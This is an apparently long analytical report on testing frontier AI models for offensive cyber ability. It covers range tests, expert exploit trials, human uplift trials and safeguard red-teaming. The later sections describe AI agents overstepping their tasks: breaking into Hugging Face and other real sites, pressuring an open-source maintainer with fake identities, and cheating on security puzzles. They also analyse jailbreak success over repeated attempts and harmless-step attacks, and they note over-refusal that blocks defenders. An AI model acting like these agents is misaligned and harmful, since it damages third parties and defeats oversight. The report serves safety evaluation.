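Other evidence gives some reason to think skilled defenders would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did much better than Sol at Zero Energy, but apparently not because it was harder to catch.

AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard isolates login secrets so that an intruder who controls one computer cannot easily steal them and use them on the next. Switching it off made the attack easier only if the models used stolen login secrets to move between machines.

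Zero Energy's software patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so any flaw that vendors had fixed in the meantime was still open. The result therefore overstates the danger to a company that installs updates promptly, but not to one that takes two or three months. Without current patches, Zero Energy was not fully hardened, so the result is compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

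The effect of leaving out cloud services is less clear. Most organizations rely on cloud providers to check logins and run security tools, and AISI calls a network without cloud services unusual. Cloud providers may detect attacks that a small company would miss, but cloud systems also give an attacker more settings to exploit. When AISI staff used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of the institute's cloud platform, they found several real ones. People and models worked together on this for two weeks, so the result does not show that a model could have attacked the platform alone.

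Zero Energy was small, so the models had less to search. But other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems, both of which give real intruders an easy way in. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up techniques or download tools.

OpenAI's safeguards were off, as is normal in capability red-teaming, but someone using the public version would have to get past them. This obstacle may be temporary, because an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites AISI as reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. He expects such models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

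### A minimum that does not apply everywhere

AISI presents the Zero Energy result as the minimum the models can do. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the result, and AISI takes the unfamiliar problem-solving as a sign that the models can do more than it observed. In comments quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also says it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

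These statements are compatible. The floor applies to the network and conditions that AISI tested, while Haigh is talking about companies that differ from that network, most importantly in having people who respond to alerts. A hypothetical model might succeed in 90% of attempts at Zero Energy and 5% of attempts against a well-staffed bank. AISI would be right that the model can do at least what it did in the range, and Haigh would be right that this does not extend to the bank. The router error further limits the floor to attackers who are already inside the network.

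Haigh does not find the result reassuring, either. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. His inference is reasonable for companies with weak passwords, old software and nobody monitoring their networks, but neither he nor AISI has estimated how many companies fit that description.

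A developer can therefore use the result to reject a claim that its model can't carry out a long attack without help, but not to estimate how often such attacks would succeed against real companies. It would need that estimate to put a figure on residual risk.

AISI plans to isolate the next version of the network properly and to test models from starting positions outside and inside it. If the Astra models succeed only from inside, measures that keep intruders out, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, would be much more useful than the current result suggests. Measuring whether models can avoid detection requires a range with defenders who respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for active defenders in cyber evaluations, and AISI said in April it intended to build ranges with real-time incident response.

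## Expert-led tests on real software and trials with human attackers

AISI built and configured the Zero Energy network, although it did not plan a route through it. Other testers give the model products people already use, such as phones, databases and browsers. Nobody has planted a flaw in these products, and the testers don't know in advance whether the model can break into them.

### Why testers moved to real products

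Tasks that testers write themselves can become too easy within months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on the hardest tier of its self-contained tasks were near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and supporting software.

Tests built on known flaws last longer, but a model may remember the answer, as Astra did on ExploitBench. They also cannot show whether a model can find unreported flaws, an ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. A tester could instead have a model search popular software and count the zero-days it finds. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* accepts that such finds are strong evidence of ability, but argues that they are hard to compare across models because they depend on the choice of software, the timing and luck. A flaw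 may also be useless to an attacker, for instance if it is in code that the installed product never runs.

FrontierCyber is Irregular's attempt to make such tests comparable. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal, and the model's starting access, tools and budget, while the model chooses its own route. In one challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. To prove success, it must recover a hidden value available only by reaching the goal. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, so solving a challenge does not always mean the model found a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw.

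Nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, so its difficulty is also unknown. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how closely researchers have already examined the code, then checks its predictions against how models perform.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it may install an app with a distinctive name on a phone that the model attacks through the browser. A browser normally cannot detect which other apps are on the phone. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably crossed one of the phone's security boundaries, even if it never reaches the goal.

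### OpenAI's trials on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's experts ran long trials of Astra on a few widely used products, including a browser and an operating system's kernel. Astra had to find unknown flaws and use them to compromise each target.

In most research of this kind, a person directs the model towards promising parts of the program and away from dead ends. OpenAI ruled this out because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone. Its experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer knowledge or ideas or steer the research.

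Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working builds and common tools such as debuggers. It ran in OpenAI's Codex software with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that can work in parallel.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser exploit. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the version that users install. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, when the browser opened a file, the exploit escaped the sandbox, the restricted environment that isolates web content, and ran commands on the computer.

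The faulty build shows why expert checks matter, since an automated grader might have counted the first exploit as a full success. It also slightly weakens the claim that Astra worked alone, because a person had to notice that the job was unfinished, even though the request to adapt the exploit gave Astra no technical help. An unskilled attacker might have tried the first version and failed.

On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine within 12 hours. This is called local privilege escalation, and it only helps an attacker who can already run programs on the computer. OpenAI's September announcement describes Astra combining several flaws, but the system card reports that it found several and used one.

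These times may understate the total work. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours of the browser trial, their combined time would have been 2,624 hours, or about 15 months of 40-hour weeks. OpenAI does not report how many subagents Astra used or what the trials cost, so it is unclear whether a small criminal group could afford the same attack.

OpenAI also does not report how many attempts it made, or whether Astra failed against other products. If the browser exploit came from a single attempt, the method used for the Zero Energy intervals would put the lower limit of the true success rate at 2.5%. This uncertainty is less of a problem than it would be for a benchmark score, because OpenAI's threshold is about what a model can do and an attacker can often try again. It is a bigger problem for the claim that Astra can exploit "many" hardened systems.

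### Irregular's assessment of Astra

Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with its own three test suites in isolated environments without access to the public internet. Irregular published the results, and OpenAI's system card adds the number of Elite challenges and the number of scenarios Sol solved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
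| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (seven challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic Challenges, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
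| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, but the difficulty labels look unreliable. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that its difficulty prediction for any single challenge may be wrong, but here whole groups seem to be misordered. The comparison between the models is still fair because both faced the same challenges.

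The Elite result is weak evidence of a limit. A model with a 41% chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about 2.5% of the time. Some of the seven may also have no solution.

Astra's successes included zero-days in widely used products. It found a flaw in an open-source database system that let it run code on the server, and Irregular reproduced the flaw in the latest release. It also found a flaw on an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra also ran code through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, which an attacker would normally have needed a second flaw to escape.

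On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Its average success rate was 59%, so it did not solve them reliably. It also solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It never failed in two of the three categories, so both unsolved challenges must have been in the third, evasion. Irregular estimates that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

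Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trials, in which Astra compromised a browser and an operating system that the company calls hardened. Both findings may be right. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, and Irregular may have given it fewer resources. Irregular and OpenAI may also define "hardened" differently, and neither has published enough about its targets for outsiders to check.

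Irregular's finding therefore does not show the upper limit of Astra's ability, but it is a good reason not to assume that success on one browser would carry over to other well-protected systems.

### Trials with human attackers

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person, although several company thresholds depend on that. Researchers can measure it directly with an uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same tasks, and compare how many finish, how far they get and how long they take. If 38% finish with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated.

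Few such trials exist for cyberattacks. The main one is a study that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

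Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting flaws. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimated gains in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

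The trial was probably too small to show whether a gain of that size was real. If each group had 40 novices and 20% of those without AI finished, an observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 38 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, the researchers would have needed about 95 novices in each group, more than took part in the whole trial. The harder chains were even less informative because almost everyone failed them, which makes it impossible to distinguish a useless model from one that helps a little.

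Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to get started without making them better at every later step. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. These differences were not significant either. Comparing only finishers also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped weaker, slower participants finish, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

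Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on. An attacker using a jailbreak or an open-weight model that no longer refuses might gain more.

### When an agent can do the whole task

RAND later ran the same challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an agent that can execute commands itself. It reports that the models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had struggled with the harder ones even with eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

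RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test the agent with novices, who might choose the wrong target or believe the agent's false report of success. One model also built on progress that another had left on the target, so its time and cost may understate the work involved.

Even so, the second experiment shows that the first is a poor guide to current risk, because an agent can do most of the work itself, while a chatbot helps only as much as its user can understand and carry out its advice. Neither experiment included defenders, who may also benefit from AI.

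### Contests and smaller studies

Other studies compare people with and without AI, but their scope is narrower. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams competed on 36 security challenges. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, says 73.3% of the AI teams completed a challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

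The teams had entered as one type or the other, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to use agents. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. RAND saw the opposite pattern. The difference might be because setting up and supervising an agent takes skill, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a question. But neither result is strong enough to show which kind of attacker gains most.

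Researchers have directly studied people doing reverse engineering, which is one part of an attack. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of 48 people, half of them novices, reports that AI raised novices' understanding of unfamiliar programs to expert level. Finding flaws was the worst use of AI, because false alarms hurt people's performance and trust. Models have improved a great deal since, so this finding may no longer hold. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) also found large gains, but for people detecting intrusions.

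Some studies that sound like uplift trials do not measure uplift in people. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues study how code from mid-2025 models could help unskilled attackers. Their benchmark has eight tasks split into harmless-looking steps and apparently involves no human attackers. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used ten security professionals as the human baseline for a time horizon like AISI's. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take an expert about three hours. That estimate does not show how much faster an expert would be with either model.

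### Thresholds that rest on tests of the model alone

OpenAI lists no trial with human attackers among its cyber capability tests of Astra. This is defensible for the Critical level, because both its criteria concern what the model does by itself. It is harder to defend for thresholds about helping people. These include Microsoft's, Google DeepMind's first uplift level, Tier 2 of OpenAI's own governance framework, and Amazon's, which concerns moderately skilled attackers. Unless the companies have run trials they have not published, their determinations at these levels rest on tests of the model alone and on expert judgement.

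A model's success in such a test is good evidence of uplift. If the model can carry out an attack from a one-line request, a novice who can get past the safeguards needs little skill to use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might get stuck at a step that a person could do in a minute, and the two together might complete an attack that neither could alone.

OpenAI's Astra results therefore probably underestimate what a skilled team could achieve with the model, because OpenAI banned expert guidance. AISI's search for misconfigurations in its own cloud platform is consistent with this, since the methods with more human effort produced more conclusive results. Such underestimates matter most for Microsoft's Critical level, which includes help for expert attackers.

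### Few targets and results that expire

Expert-led tests take so much work that they cover few targets. OpenAI ran a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, while its account of its expert trials describes two products. Experts also have to decide what counts as a hardened system and whether a partial success is meaningful. Irregular uses an AI agent to help review the records, but it calibrates the agent against experts' grades and still requires objective proof of a full solution.

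Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI withholds the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the exploits work, because some users may not yet have protection. Irregular also leaves out technical details. Withholding these details is the right choice for safety, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's claim that the two products were properly hardened.

These results also go out of date. Once a tester reports a flaw and the maintainers fix it, the same attack no longer works on the current version. Testers can keep an old version, but a later model's training data may describe the flaw. The tests can become harder as vendors add defences, or easier as attack techniques become public. Irregular therefore compares models only when they are tested on the same version of FrontierCyber at the same time, and does not treat runs from June and September as comparable even on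 the same version. To measure progress, it has to retest the older model alongside each new one.

Staying silent about the flaws could keep a test usable for longer, but real users would remain exposed. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches after the trials and promptly informed the maintainers. Irregular is also disclosing the flaws that Astra found.

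## Tests of safeguards against misuse

OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring the model Critical. Its framework allows this if the company judges the model's safeguards good enough. The risk then depends on whether an attacker can get the model to use its abilities for them, which testers check through safeguard red-teaming.

### The layers between an attacker and the model

The first layer is refusal, which developers train into the model. The second is a set of classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and can block a reply. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide whether a reply breaks the rules. In higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the reply for a further check.

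The third layer is account monitoring, which tracks what a user does over time. If an account looks suspicious, OpenAI may apply stricter refusals, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. The fourth is vetted access, which lets approved defenders do work that the classifiers block for everyone else, such as large-scale automated searches for flaws. OpenAI says it aims to reduce its dependence on any single safeguard.

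Developers can test refusals and classifiers before release by running test prompts. Account monitoring is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts it misses.

### How often a model refuses a jailbreak

OpenAI had AI attackers write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and counted how many each model refused. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the test partly covers unfamiliar attacks. These are the OpenAI results for cyber prompts:

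| Model | Share refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

Astra complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol with 41%, nearly five times as many. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to get past earlier GPT models. The uncertainty intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the gap, but they only apply to prompts like these. Astra's 91.5% resistance rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, in which few people attempt a jailbreak.

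Astra was weakest at refusing cyber prompts. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence. One likely reason for the gap is that defenders may also ask for exploits, which makes it harder for the model to learn which requests to refuse.

The test covers only the model, and a customer would also have to get past the classifiers. A high refusal rate is not always a good sign, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores on its jailbreak tests may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

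Other developers' refusal rates can be compared with Astra's only if they were measured with the same prompts and the same rules about what to refuse. A prompt written to jailbreak GPT models may be a poor test of Claude or Gemini. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make comparisons easier.

### What repeated attempts do to a refusal rate

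An attacker who fails once can try again. If Astra refused each attempt independently with probability 0.915, it would refuse ten in a row with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. The attacker would therefore get help at least once 59% of the time. Eight attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of getting help. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of 59%, two attempts would be enough for better than even odds.

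This is an illustration, not an estimate for real traffic, because real attempts are not independent. If 8.5% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, repeating a failed prompt would achieve nothing, but anyone with a working prompt would succeed every time. Testers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without redesign.

OpenAI also tests its models against a persistent automated attacker, which converses with the model and adapts to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the improvement extends to longer tasks.

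The harm from a single safeguard failure depends on the kind of attack. OpenAI is less concerned about one harmful reply getting past its safeguards in biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. A cyber agent can work for hours after one accepted request, so a single failure may do more damage unless another safeguard stops the agent partway.

### When two layers fail together

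Suppose, as an illustration, that a model complies with 8.5% of attacks and a classifier misses 10% (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.85% of attacks, or about one in 118. If the classifier misses every attack that the model complies with, both fail on 8.5% and the classifier adds no protection. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 8% in the first case and 59% in the second. A second safeguard can therefore add little protection, even if it works well alone, when it fails on the same attacks as the first.

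The model and the classifier are likely to miss the same harmful request when it resembles legitimate security work. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Testers can measure how much the failures overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard alone and then against both together.

Account bans limit the number of attempts per account. If OpenAI closed every account after ten attempts and the first two layers failed independently, an attacker would need about 12 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, but a small one if an email address is enough.

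### How long experts need

Red-teamers can also measure safeguards by how long it takes to defeat them. In December 2025, the UK government reported that AISI's experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and protection varied between companies.

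Having to spend several hours finding a jailbreak will put off a casual user, but a criminal group with a specialist can do it in a day. The group also needs to do this work only once, since a universal jailbreak works until the developer notices and fixes it. How long a jailbreak keeps working may therefore matter as much as how long it takes to find. The department does not say whether the 40-fold figure comes from cyber requests, so it may not apply to them.

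According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

The four private organizations that found no qualifying jailbreak for Astra had an advantage over ordinary customers, because the test interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But a jailbreak that worked for only a few tasks, or left the model much weaker, could fail to qualify, because OpenAI considered both how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much of its hacking ability the model kept. OpenAI does not report how many hours these testers spent, so their result is hard to compare with AISI's.

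One measured part of OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years, not counting computing time for the models that wrote the attacks. Previously known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. The jailbreaks that worked all used new methods.

The successful jailbreaks show that weaknesses remained after training, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. However, much of this work relied on access to the model's hidden reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, so an outsider might not have found the same jailbreaks.

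### Attacks made of harmless-looking steps

Tests of single requests measure whether a model refuses forbidden ones, but an attacker may never need to make a forbidden request. Explaining what a patch changed and checking whether a server is up to date, for example, are routine tasks for a defender. A model that helps with each task has followed its rules, so a grader that looks at one reply at a time will mark every reply correct. The harm comes from combining the tasks, and only someone who sees the whole operation can recognize it. The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 divided their work this way.

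OpenAI acknowledges that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products, and says it assesses risk at the level of a whole campaign. Its monitoring covers more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company. These measures help little if an attacker does half the work with another developer's model.

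A better test would have someone pursue a harmful goal over many requests and record where the safeguards intervene. OpenAI ran a similar test in a controlled lab with Dragos, an industrial security company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the requests progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorization.

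The models in this test had fewer cyber restrictions than the public versions. Dragos' chief AI officer described how one model, with almost no information, identified the industrial equipment in a simulated power plant and found two zero-days in engineering software. This finding concerns the models' ability. For a test of safeguards, it would be more useful to measure how far the model got before a protection stopped it.

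### Wider access for defenders

Defenders need many of the abilities that the safeguards block, so OpenAI offers them two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives approved users models specially trained for security, which they can use to confirm that an exploit works or to test systems they are authorized to attack.

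In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* described Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI says that vetted users of Astra are still monitored and that the most dangerous kinds of help remain off limits to them.

OpenAI measured how many security tasks the models completed with standard access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
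|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Playing the attacker in a security exercise | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests, even with Blue. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the programme still has limits.

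Astra's 2.4% is good evidence that the safeguards stop people who ask for an exploit openly, but weak evidence that they stop people who disguise the request. The 92% suggests what an attacker could gain by stealing a defender's account or passing the vetting under a false identity. This is a realistic concern because criminals already break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models.

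The identity check is therefore itself a safeguard, and testers should try to defeat it as they do the others. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Blue, and it restricts access in high-risk jurisdictions.

Misuse is a greater concern with Daybreak Red. In November, OpenAI began offering some customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for Astra in September. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI added or strengthened protections for this model, including against stolen credentials.

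The potential benefit is also large. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards stop

Axios reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. OpenAI warned that the extra checks with Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Some interruptions come from a separate system that monitors the model for unauthorized actions.

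False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 96% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A stricter setting would catch some of the ten malicious requests it missed but would also block more requests from defenders.

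The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI stated in its GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards may have caught far more attacks, applied a broader definition of "potentially harmful", or both. The figure also excludes harmful activity that got through. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

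In early tests, November's two GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, which does not give the size of the drop. A newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor, so developers have to repeat these tests for every release.

In response, OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests and tightened the default restrictions on cyber help. It acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research into security flaws and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote working exploits far more often than its predecessor but gave ordinary defenders less help. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals only for a small group approved for Daybreak Red.

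Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version of GPT-6.2 OpenAI released for everyday chat on 23 November is similarly more resistant to jailbreaks but slightly more likely to refuse difficult prompts unnecessarily.

### Models with public weights

Almost all of these protections depend on the developer running the model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or vetting. The trained refusals are part of the model, but users can remove them with further training. The developer also cannot fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded.

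A refusal rate of 91.5% would therefore provide almost no reassurance about a model with public weights. The developer has to assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities, so the relevant evidence is a capability test on a version trained not to refuse. The same applies if someone steals the weights of a closed model, which is why OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can access them.

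If open-weight models are four to six months behind, as AISI estimates, the restrictions on Astra keep its abilities from most attackers for only about that long.

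## What models did during cyber tests without being asked

In several cyber tests in 2026, models that were given a security puzzle to solve went on to attack systems outside it, including some that belonged to real companies. Developers use vetting, classifiers and account bans to stop people who want help with an attack, but no such person was involved in these tests.

The harm depends on how often a model oversteps its task and how good it is at hacking. Suppose a model oversteps in 1% of runs and breaks in in 10% of those cases, causing 10 break-ins in 10,000 runs. If its successor oversteps half as often but succeeds in 40% of those cases, it would cause 20. The developer could truthfully say the successor behaves better, even though it causes twice as many break-ins.

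### Tests that reached real companies

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began during a run of ExploitGym. OpenAI says that difficult problems in that benchmark, some of which may have no solution, were central to the incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents responsible came from its own test.

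The test's isolation had failed. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is less reassuring for capability tests, which usually run without such safeguards. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and network controls, and its monitors for Astra alert staff who can stop a run. Astra models must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI makes them widely available to its employees as coding agents.

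Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It has since counted four incidents, all in cyber evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic says Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It could have missed a case that left no such signs or that Claude misjudged.

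OpenAI (2026) describes a very similar error at Irregular, one of its testing partners. The models were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet, and the fictional target in one CTF task happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected. It also told other developers about related incidents in the same environment, so some of the cases that different companies reported may have the same cause.

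The misconfigured tests are weaker evidence of bad conduct than the Hugging Face break-in. A model that has been told everything it can reach is simulated does not knowingly break a rule when it attacks a real website, although the website's owner suffers the same damage as it would from a knowing violation.

### AISI's 122 runs on the open internet

AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

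In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

The counts are a poor estimate of how often each model would do this. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because an agent left accounts and instructions in public places, where later agents found and used them. One of Sol's two actions involved a login token that another developer's model had left behind.

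No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The error cannot explain every case, because agents overstepped in other runs even though they had what they needed to solve the task.

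The activity started on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. The team detected it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

### How often models cheat at security puzzles

A week before it discovered the incident, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of the same kind of behaviour on a smaller scale. The study defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that serves as a shortcut to the goal. AISI used an automated monitor to look for such actions in the records of CTF runs. None of the prompts encouraged cheating.

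All five models tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If AISI ran the other models about as often as GPT-5.4, the difference between the highest and lowest rates in the table is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

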